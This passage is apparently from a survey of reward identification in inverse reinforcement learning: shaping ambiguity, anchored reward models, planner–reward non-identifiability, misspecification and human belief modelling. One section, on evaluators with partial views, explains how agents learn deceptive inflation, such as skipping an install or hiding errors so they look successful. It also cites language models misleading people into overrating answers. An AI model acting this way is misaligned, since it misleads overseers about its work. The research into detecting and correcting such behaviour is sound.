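A deadline can have much the same effect as a second discount factor. On the last step only the immediate reward matters, while earlier choices also depend on what comes afterwards. A learner can sometimes separate immediate reward from the value of later outcomes by watching how a single demonstrator's behaviour changes as time runs out.

Whether this works depends on the environment. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) proves necessary and sufficient conditions for environments where the outcome of each action is certain, and gives efficient algorithms for checking them. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) extends such tests to uncertain outcomes. It distinguishes strong identifiability, where only a constant added to the reward at every step remains unknown,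 from weak identifiability, where the learner knows the return of every path up to one constant for each starting state. The time needed to check strong identifiability grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Checking weak identifiability can take far longer, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length.

Shehab and colleagues tried their test on a 5-by-5 grid with a deadline of 15 steps. The agent's moves succeeded 90 percent of the time; otherwise it stayed put or moved to a random neighbouring square. One demonstrator was enough for strong identifiability until the researchers removed the possibility of staying put.

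If an agent on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square on every step, it alternates between black and white. Adding 3 to the reward on every black square then adds the same total to every path from a given start, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. If the agent could stay put, it could keep collecting the bonus on a black square, and its choices would reveal the bonus.

### Fixing part of the reward in advance

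When the data don't determine the reward, further assumptions can narrow the possibilities. The most familiar is that the reward is a weighted combination of known features. If the only features are minutes and flowerbeds, no choice of weights can produce a special bonus for a courtyard, so most shaped rewards are ruled out. Shehab and colleagues show that known features can even determine the last unknown constant, provided no combination of them gives the same reward everywhere. For rewards that can change over time, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers two other assumptions, that the reward changes only rarely or that it combines a small number of features.

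Similar restrictions apply to the method used to learn a reward for the ant that crawled after losing the use of two legs. The method splits what it learns into a reward and a potential, and the reward is meant to carry over to new conditions. Kang examines when that split is unique. The reward must depend only on the state, actions must have deterministic outcomes, the demonstrations must cover a sufficiently connected set of states, and training must reach its exact optimum. The ant's success shows that the method can work, but the split is guaranteed to be unique only under these narrow conditions, and the shaping ambiguity returns if any of them fails.

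Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state instead. In one study of when a bus company replaces its engines, for example, the modeller takes the cost of a new engine as given. As Kang explains, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that fixing these rewards determines the rest of the reward function. The known reward gives an equation for the value of each state, and the choice probabilities then give the values of the other actions.

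Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can describe. But it is harmless only in the original environment. If the anchor action's true reward varies between states and the modeller sets it to zero, the result is a shaped version of the true reward, which can give wrong predictions under new dynamics in the same way as in the rerouted left turn example.

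Language models can have anchors too. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use them to learn how much people disagree about an answer as well as how good it is on average. In their model, the quality that a person sees in answer $y$ to prompt $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $r(x,y)$ and standard deviation $s(x,y)$. The probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

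$$\Phi_N\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2 + s(x,y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi_N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to all the means changes nothing, and neither does doubling all the means and spreads together. Comparisons therefore can't determine the level or the scale.

The remedy is to ask two absolute questions about each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Let the two thresholds be $t_1 < t_2$, let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of people who put the answer above each, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points at which $\Phi_N$ equals those shares. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

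$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = t_1 + s\, z_1$$

Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1. If 69 percent of people call an answer at least acceptable and 31 percent call it good, its mean is 0.5 and its spread is 1. If the shares for another answer are 60 and 40 percent, its mean is also 0.5 but its spread is about 2, so people disagree more about it. In a direct comparison, each answer would win half the time, just as they would if everyone thought the two were identical.

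The thresholds are the same for every prompt, so they also remove the offset that makes scores incomparable across prompts. This works only if "acceptable" means the same for a recipe as for medical advice. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, the model with two anchors recovered both the mean and the spread, while models trained only on comparisons did not. It also outperformed the alternatives on four real datasets in which people's preferences diverged. Fang and colleagues made the anchor labels for those datasets by applying cut-offs to scores from other reward models or from judges. The learned reward therefore takes its level and scale from those scores, and inherits any bias the scorers have towards certain kinds of prompts.

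## Separating what people want from how they decide

When the delivery robot's owner takes route C every day, the robot infers that she cares about flowers. This assumes that she usually chooses what she prefers. But she would also take C every day if she enjoyed long walks, loved to see flowers trampled and always picked the route she liked least.

The ambiguities described so far remain even if the learner knows exactly how the person chooses. The problem gets much harder if the learner has to infer that too.

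### Planners

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner $p$ as a function that takes a person's reward function $R$ and returns the policy she follows. The planner includes all her reasoning, habits, biases and mistakes. The Boltzmann choice rule is one example. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

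The robot can observe only $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann let it know $\pi$ completely, including what the owner would do in situations that have never come up, so more observation can't help. At least four pairs explain an owner who always takes C:

| How she decides | What she wants | What a robot serving her would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best route | To avoid minutes (−1 each) and trampled flowerbeds (−5 each) | Take C |
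| Picks the worst route | More minutes (+1 each) and more trampled flowerbeds (+5 each) | Take A |
| Takes C whatever she wants | Nothing | Take any route |
| Does whatever pays most right now | To do exactly what she does (+1 each time) | Copy her everywhere |

We can't distinguish the first two rows by looking at the owner's mistakes. At temperature 1, an owner who sometimes errs takes C on 70.5 percent of trips. If we reverse the signs of both her reward and $\beta$ in the Boltzmann rule, the product $\beta r$ stays the same, and so do all the frequencies. Observing her in a second environment can expose potential shaping, but it can't distinguish these rows, because both pairs of reward and decision rule predict the same behaviour everywhere.

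### The argument against simplicity

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. Their argument has three premises:

1. Any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner.
2. Some useless pairs are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be, and the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.
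3. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the useless ones.

If these are true, a learner that prefers simple explanations won't discover what the person wants, however much behaviour it sees.

To prove that any reward fits the observed behaviour $\pi$, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$ for every $R$, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward.

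Perhaps the robot could still find a policy that does reasonably well under every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that limits this. For any policy $\pi$ the robot might follow, and any reward $R$ and its negative,

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \big(\max V_R - V_R^\pi\big) + \big(V_R^\pi - \min V_R\big) = \max V_R - \min V_R$$

Here $V_R^\pi$ is the policy's expected return under $R$, and the maximum and minimum are over all policies. The right-hand side is the largest regret possible under $R$, so the robot's regret must be at least half of that under at least one of $R$ and $-R$. On the owner's street, returns range from −7 to −4, so the largest possible regret is 3. The robot's safest plan is to alternate between A and C, which has a regret of 1.5 whether she loves flowers or hates them.

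To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any pair that explains $\pi$ can be turned into a program for $\pi$ by adding a few lines that apply the planner to the reward. In the other direction, a program for $\pi$ needs only a few extra lines to become the planner $p_\pi$, which always returns $\pi$, together with a reward of zero. So for every pair $(p, R)$ that explains the behaviour,

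$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of those extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter than the one in which the owner wants nothing. The same reasoning covers the pair in which she wants to do exactly what she does.

For the reversed pair, define the planner $-p$ by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

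so it explains the behaviour too, and its program is longer by about two minus signs. If the robot gives $R$ and $-R$ even odds, every route has an expected return of zero, and the robot has no reason to prefer any of them.

### Is the reasonable explanation really more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for their last premise but label it a conjecture. Proving it would require a formal definition of "reasonable", and they point out that such a definition would probably already solve the problem.

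One of their arguments concerns how much detail an account of human bias requires. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner has to get all such effects right. But most of this detail is already in the policy, which records what people pay after seeing each number. The reasonable pair adds a judgement of how much they ought to have paid.

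Their better argument is that these added judgements vary. In 1984, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices between certain gambles were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the right pair depends on who is judging and what they have just heard, it must contain information that the policy lacks. This is evidence that any particular person's judgements take many extra bits to describe, though some acceptable pair might still have a short description.

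Armstrong and Mindermann also note that philosophers and economists have spent centuries looking for a simple rule without finding one. This is weaker evidence, since short programs can be very hard to find.

The first two premises are enough to show that simplicity doesn't pick out the right answer. The conjecture is needed only to show that simplicity favours wrong answers over the right one. If the reasonable pair takes 100 more bits to describe than a useless one, a simplicity prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes the reasonable pair about $10^{30}$ times less likely. If it takes no extra bits, the robot still can't tell it from the reversed pair.

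### Objections

Program length depends on the programming language. In a language where the single character "0" means the reasonable pair, that pair is the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers. They also admit that deciding which languages are reasonable is a long-standing open problem. Still, someone has to judge which pair is right before giving it a one-character name, so using such a language doesn't remove the need for human judgement.

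Other measures of simplicity don't work much better. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the explanation that the owner wants nothing, and limiting only the planner's still allows the explanation that she wants to do whatever she does. A learner could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but a program could meet that requirement by splitting the possible situations into two groups and using one of these useless explanations in the first group and the other in the second. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't rule out the useless explanations either, because the planner that ignores the reward takes about as long to run as the policy.

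A more promising objection is that we have evidence besides behaviour, because we might be able to look at how the owner reaches her decisions. Asking her what she wants isn't enough, since her answer is also behaviour, and someone who always acts against her own wishes might misreport them too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice decides to call. Her call fits two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and have calculated that her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he will.

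If Alice were a program, we could inspect it to see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or when it is below. This can provide evidence that her policy alone doesn't. But we would need to know that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. The argument applies to these inferences too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone.

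### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call these shared beliefs normative assumptions. They concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Observing behaviour can't confirm these assumptions, because pairs that violate them fit the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

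Some examples are:

- People get what they want more often than they would by chance.
- If someone regrets a choice, it was probably a mistake.
- A person plans in the same way in similar tasks.
- Rewards depend on outcomes such as minutes and flowerbeds.

The assumption that the owner does better than chance rules out the reversed pair, because under the reversed reward she would score +4 by always taking C, while a random choice would average +5.33. It doesn't rule out the pair in which she wants to do exactly what she does, since she then gets everything she wants. To rule that out, the robot also needs the assumption about outcomes. The earlier reward-learning methods made both assumptions by combining the Boltzmann rule with a list of features.

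Biology might supply the planner instead. Some researchers try to explain biases as efficient shortcuts that suited the environments in which people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which they don't. A language model is another possible source, because it learns from a lot of text in which people describe each other's aims and mistakes. A robot could ask one whether the owner's detour looks like care or confusion. But the answer would reflect the judgements of whoever wrote the text, and Miller's study suggests that such judgements differ between cultures.

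The assumptions matter even more if the robot can influence its owner. Suppose it shows her a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product. If the robot assumes that she is always rational, it must conclude that she wanted the product. If it assumes that her reward stayed the same, the purchase may have high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann use high regret to define when a machine has overridden someone's preferences. They point out that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences perfectly would take control away from that person.

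### How wrong can the choice model be?

Every method of reward learning assumes some planner, and no simple planner describes people exactly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless. Suppose the person's true reward is $R^*$ and she really behaves according to a planner $g$, but the learner assumes $f$. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward $R_H$ for which

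$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The question is when $R_H$ must have the same best policies as $R^*$, or must rank all policies in the same order. If the learner knows the dynamics and the discount, the answers are:

| What the learner assumes | When the best policies are sure to be right | When the whole ranking is sure to be right |
|---|---|---|
| The person never errs | Only if that is true and she uses every tied action | Never |
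| The Boltzmann rule | If she takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | If at most the temperature is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | If at most the weight on randomness is wrong, and in some other cases with no simple description | If at most the weight on randomness is wrong |

Suppose the owner takes C on 80 percent of trips and A and B on 10 percent each, because when she errs she picks one of the other routes at random. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann rule correctly infers that C is best. But since A and B are equally common, it also infers that they are equally good, and so concludes that a flowerbed is worth three minutes to her instead of five. The robot will choose well among these routes but may not among new ones.

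The Boltzmann rule tolerates many kinds of random error, as long as the best action is the most common one. Systematic biases can make a worse action the most common. If someone smokes every day but wants to quit, a robot using the rule will infer that the person wants to smoke.

None of these models guarantees a similar ranking of policies when the discount or the dynamics are slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), though their 2023 paper had presumed otherwise. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. However small the error, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

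Assuming the wrong discount or dynamics is risky for the same reasons as using a learned reward in a new environment. Potential shaping cancels only at one discount, and redistribution cancels only under one set of dynamics. A robot that assumes the wrong discount can avoid the problem by planning with that discount in the same environment, because it will still choose the actions its owner chooses most often. Getting the discount exactly right isn't realistic, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

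Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Suppose one owner loses 0.001 of reward per minute and 0.005 per flowerbed, and another gains those amounts. At temperature 1 both choose almost at random, and their route frequencies differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A robot that has measured the frequencies slightly wrong could therefore get the owner's preferences exactly backwards. The mistake would do little harm if the temperature is in fact 1, because an owner with such a small reward hardly cares. It could do much more harm if the temperature is 1,000, because the same frequencies then come from an owner who cares a thousand times as much but chooses very erratically.

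These theorems again describe the worst case, and experiments have found less severe problems. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues tested many models of human bias in *Human irrationality* (2021) and found that wrong models could cause large errors, but these shrank as the models improved. The paper also shows that a bias can make the reward easier to infer. In one example, two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from both, so their choice doesn't reveal which reward is larger, while an over-optimistic person reveals it by heading for the larger one.

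### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

When people compare two clips of an agent, the usual choice model assumes that they tend to prefer the one with the higher sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because it contains no damage, but most people would probably prefer the second.

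Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge how good the decisions were. They define the regret of a clip $x$ as

$$\text{regret}(x) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

where $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are $V$ and $Q$ for the best policy. The probability that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ is then $\sigma(\text{regret}(y) - \text{regret}(x))$. If outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the regret is the best return available at the start of the clip, minus the rewards collected during it and the best return still available at the end.

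Suppose the robot is four minutes from the owner's door. In one clip it walks towards the door for a minute, and in the other it walks away for a minute. The reward in each is −1, so the summed-reward model predicts she will pick each clip half the time. Walking towards the door has no regret. Walking away leaves the robot five minutes from the door, so its regret is $-4 - (-1 - 5) = 2$. The regret model predicts she will prefer the first clip 88 percent of the time.

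Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare clips by regret, unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips determine which policies are optimal. A clip of optimal actions has zero regret, and any other clip has positive regret. The clips that are never judged worse than another therefore contain exactly the optimal actions in each state. This holds even if the person never makes a mistake. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if the comparisons determine the optimal policies, even if they don't determine a unique reward function.

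Summed reward offers no such guarantee, because error-free comparisons of outcomes don't show whether a gamble is worth taking, whereas comparisons of regret do. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and declining it pays nothing. Someone who compares regret would prefer even the losing clip to declining, because taking the gamble was the right decision. If the prize were 9, she would prefer declining even to the winning clip. When clips are a single step long, comparisons of summed reward also can't reveal the discount, because it has no effect on the reward of one step.

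Knox and colleagues tested both models on people they recruited online and taught to play a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On comparisons not used in training, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57 percent, against 54 percent for summed reward. The regret model fit these people's answers better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

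The difference mattered most when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model usually still performed slightly better. The game had no chance events, so the experiment didn't test whether people would prefer a losing gamble to a safe choice. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can affect which they judge.

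*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people compare regret but the learner assumes they compare summed reward. The learner treats the negative regret of each step as its reward, so the step towards the door gets 0 and the step away gets −2. When outcomes are certain, this is the true reward with potential shaping, where each state's potential is $V^*$, so the best route stays the same. But if a road closes, the old values are wrong and the learned reward can mislead the robot.

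The regret model is also harder to use, because the learner must recompute the best possible return each time it adjusts the reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the summed-reward model remains appealing because it is simpler and much research builds on it. It also cites a proof that the main method for training language models on human preferences can be derived from either model.

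### Learning the biases too

If the choice model is wrong, perhaps an algorithm can learn a better one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) lists some specific biases and uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them a person has. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1 + kd)$ of its value. With $k = 1$, $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later, $100 now is worth almost twice as much as $110 tomorrow.

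In one example, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes on the way. The algorithm infers either that she chooses very erratically or that she didn't foresee the temptation. In the second case, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. When an agent chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, the algorithm gave a 59 percent probability that the agent preferred the café. A model that didn't allow for unforeseen temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

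Evans and colleagues also showed such paths to 120 people, along with earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. This confirms that the algorithm's inferences are much like people's, but it doesn't show that those inferences are right, because the participants presumably share the normative assumptions that the researchers built into the algorithm.

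The method can find only the biases on its list. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner with a neural network. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids. Six made no random errors: one was optimal, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or one of two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. The other six were noisy versions of these. Shah and colleagues then planned with each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward they got:

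| How the learner treats the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes it is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| Learns it from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns it together with the rewards, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| The same, without the near-optimal start | 2.6% |

The last row fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without the normative assumption that people are close to optimal, the algorithm learned almost nothing about what they wanted, but it was still the best at predicting what they would do. When the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, it correctly predicted 72 percent of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 percent for the version with the near-optimal start. So accurate predictions of behaviour, even in new surroundings, are not evidence that a learned reward is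 right.

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner gained much less reward than was lost by using a neural network, which plans only approximately. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner got 98.1 percent of the maximum reward, while the learned planners got less than 90. But their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner beat the learned planner with the near-optimal start on all six demonstrators without random errors, but lost to it on all six noisy ones, twice scoring below 9 percent. Real people are noisy, so assuming the wrong planner may lose more reward than planning approximately. The simulated demonstrators also kept the same bias in every task, whereas Shah and colleagues think real people's biases probably vary between tasks.

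## False beliefs, limited views and changing preferences

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If he wants tuna, his reasoning is sound but he is wrong about the can, so correcting for biases in how he decides wouldn't help.

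### One choice, two unknowns

Suppose one can holds tuna and the other holds anchovies, and Ben thinks the left one holds tuna with probability $q$. Let $d$ be his reward for tuna, $r_T$, minus his reward for anchovies, $r_A$. He then expects the left can to beat the right one by

$$[q\,r_T + (1-q)\,r_A] - [(1-q)\,r_T + q\,r_A] = (2q - 1)\,d$$

Under the Boltzmann choice rule, his choices depend only on this product. It is 1.6 if he is 90 percent sure that the left can holds tuna and he prefers tuna by 2. It is also 1.6 if he prefers anchovies by 2 and is wrongly 90 percent sure that the left can holds anchovies, or if he is 70 percent sure that it holds tuna and prefers tuna by 4. At temperature 1 he takes the left can 83 percent of the time in all three cases, so his choices can't distinguish them. Rawat and Rust describe choices in both economics and inverse reinforcement learning as depending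 on rewards and on beliefs about what actions will lead to, so the problem is general.

A learner needs evidence that bears on only one of the two to separate a person's beliefs from their values. De Font-Reaulx recommends a Bayesian method developed by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, which starts with probabilities for both what the person believes and what they value. Suppose Ben is equally likely to want tuna or anchovies, and one shopper in ten misreads the label. If he takes the anchovies, the learner should put the probability that he wants them at 90 percent. If good evidence that he hates anchovies had already lowered that probability to 1 percent, the learner should instead put the probability that he misread the label at 92 percent.

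Changing a person's belief also helps show what they want. If a shop assistant points to the label and Ben puts the can back, $q$ has changed while $d$ has stayed the same, so he probably wanted tuna.

Once the learner knows this, it should get him tuna. De Font-Reaulx leaves open a harder case, in which a person smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health. A learner would buy him cigarettes if it attached the reward to smoking, but not if it attached the reward to pleasure and health. Telling him the truth would avoid the conflict only if he believed it.

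### Judging only what is visible

People who give feedback also have beliefs about what the agent did. When ChatGPT searches the web, for example, users rate its answer without seeing the pages it found. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only observations $o$ and assigns a probability $B(s \mid o)$ to each course of events $s$ that might lie behind them. If $G(s)$ is the true return, the evaluator values what she sees at

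$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

and makes comparisons by the Boltzmann rule using these values. The standard algorithm assumes that she saw everything. It therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, and trains the agent to do whatever looks best.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. It can skip NumPy, install it with default logging, which reports only errors, or install it with a long log that also reports success. The evaluator sees only the log, so if it doesn't mention NumPy, the agent either succeeded or never tried. The installation works half the time. Suppose that a success is worth 5 more than skipping, a failure is worth 1 less, and reading a long log after a success costs 2. The first figure follows from the results that Lang and colleagues report, and the other two are invented to complete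 the example. What the evaluator sees then depends on how likely she thinks it is that silence means success:

| What the agent does | True average return | How it looks if she trusts silence 90% | How it looks if she trusts silence 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs it with default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs it with a long log | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Default logging is best, but the agent learns to skip the installation if its evaluator is trusting and to write long logs if the evaluator is suspicious. The agents that Lang and colleagues trained on simulated feedback made the same choices.

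The two failures are called deceptive inflation and overjustification. Let $\bar E^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy's return, and $\bar E^-$ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and looks better to her. It shows overjustification if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower true return. For example, a doctoral student is overjustifying if they spend the whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work and leave no time to plan the next step. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

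Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best, provided each course of events always produces the same observations. The reason is that

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

where $J$ is a policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is how good it looks. The learned policy looks better than the best one and is actually worse, so the left side is larger for the learned policy. Either $\bar E^+$ must have risen or $\bar E^-$ must have fallen.

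The second definition covers more cases than its name suggests. With the trusting evaluator, skipping NumPy counts as both failures, because the agent never succeeds and she therefore has no successes to underestimate.

Similar behaviour has appeared in language models. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models misled people who had little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

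### Correcting for what the evaluator couldn't see

If the learner knows what the evaluator believes, it can sometimes work back to the true return. Suppose a hedge hides the garden, so the delivery robot's owner sees only how long each trip takes. She thinks a 2-minute trip crossed the flowerbed with probability 90 percent and a 5-minute trip with probability 10 percent. With her usual penalties of 1 per minute and 5 per flowerbed, she values the trips at −6.5 and −5.5, and so picks the longer one 73 percent of the time. A learner that assumes she saw everything infers a flowerbed penalty $f$ of 4. One that knows her beliefs and the penalty for a minute can solve

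$$0.8f - 3 = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = 5$$

If she thought the two trips equally likely to have crossed the flowerbed, $f$ would cancel and no number of comparisons would reveal it.

Lang and colleagues give the general condition. Unlimited comparisons determine the true return up to an added constant if and only if every nonzero change to the returns that some reward function could produce has a nonzero average under at least one of the evaluator's beliefs. The NumPy example satisfies this condition, but another of their examples, in which the agent installs a different package, CUDA, does not. The agent can hide error messages during the installation, and a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The comparisons determine only an average of the returns in these two cases, so a reward function can still fit them if it gives an arbitrarily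 large bonus for success when the agent would have hidden an error.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four simulated cases in which the standard method fails, two from each example. Taking the evaluator's beliefs into account led to the best policy in three. In the fourth, a CUDA case, the agent kept hiding errors. They attributed the success in the other CUDA case to luck, since the data left the return ambiguous in both.

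They also prove that when the true return is recoverable, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. How small the errors must be depends on how much the beliefs vary. In the hedge example, the owner's two probabilities differ by 0.8. If the learner assumes a difference of 0.75, it infers a penalty of 5.3. But if her probabilities were 55 and 45 percent and the learner assumed a difference of 0.05 instead of 0.1, it would infer a penalty of 10.

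### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by its features, since nobody could write down an evaluator's probability for every possible course of events, and people don't think that way anyway. For each observation, the evaluator believes that each feature is present to some degree, and their rating is the weighted sum of these amounts. In the earlier example of the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp a ball, a learner given the evaluators' beliefs would attribute their praise to grasping, not to hovering in front of the ball.

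With the hedge in place, the owner believes that the short trip involved 2 minutes and 0.9 flowerbeds and the long one 5 minutes and 0.1 flowerbeds. If she could rate trips with exact numbers, two ratings would determine both weights:

$$2w_1 + 0.9w_2 = -6.5, \quad 5w_1 + 0.1w_2 = -5.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_1 = -1,\; w_2 = -5$$

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity in the return. They prove that this holds if the true features of every possible course of events can be written as a weighted combination of the features the person infers from various observations. The beliefs can be false, as the owner's are here, but they have to be varied enough and the learner has to know them. If some trips are noisy and the owner never suspects it, no combination of her beliefs includes noise, so the learner can't tell how much noise matters to her. The same would be true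 of security holes in code that a reviewer never suspects.

In practice, no one has a list of the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A learner can use different features if a linear translation converts them into the person's own features and also matches the person's beliefs. For example, a model that tracks tulip beds and rose beds separately can be used for an owner who thinks only of flowerbeds, because the two amounts add up to the total she uses. Such a model is safe to use if it is also complete, but completeness is harder to achieve with more features, since the person's beliefs then have to vary in more ways.

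The paper suggests building these models from large language models, whose internal activity other researchers have mapped linearly onto features people can understand. It is theoretical and leaves open whether a language model's features can be translated into an evaluator's beliefs accurately enough.

### People who are still learning

Someone new to films may try several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a predictor that observes such a person's choices but not the resulting rewards. The person's reward function stays fixed while their knowledge of it improves. What the predictor can infer about that function depends on how the person learns.

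If the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, the predictor can guess that the person's latest choice is the best one. When the person faces the same choice each time and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the person's own total regret. But the person may keep picking the same option, so the predictor can't be sure of learning anything about the others.

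Alternatively, the person might follow the Boltzmann rule using their current estimates of the rewards, with the total error in those estimates growing more slowly than the number of choices. The predictor can then infer the rewards by counting how often the person has chosen each option since the beginning and inverting the rule. Early mistakes matter less as the number of choices grows.

Suppose the robot's owner is new to her street, takes each of the three routes ten times, and then settles into her usual habits at temperature 1. After another 100 trips, her full record implies penalties of about 0.81 per minute and 3.4 per flowerbed. After another 1,000, the figures are 0.98 and 4.7, close to the true 1 and 5.

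Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the predictor's average error shrinks in this way. Their proof extends to tasks with many states, where the predictor estimates $Q$ and states the person rarely visits count for less. But the predictor must know the temperature and have an agreed zero point for the rewards. The person must also have tried every option, and the guarantee weakens if they rarely choose some options. The strongest assumption is that the person's estimates become accurate. Someone who dislikes their first thriller and never watches another may never find out that they would have loved the genre. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test their results on people, and they acknowledge that their Boltzmann model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

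### Whose preferences count, earlier or later?

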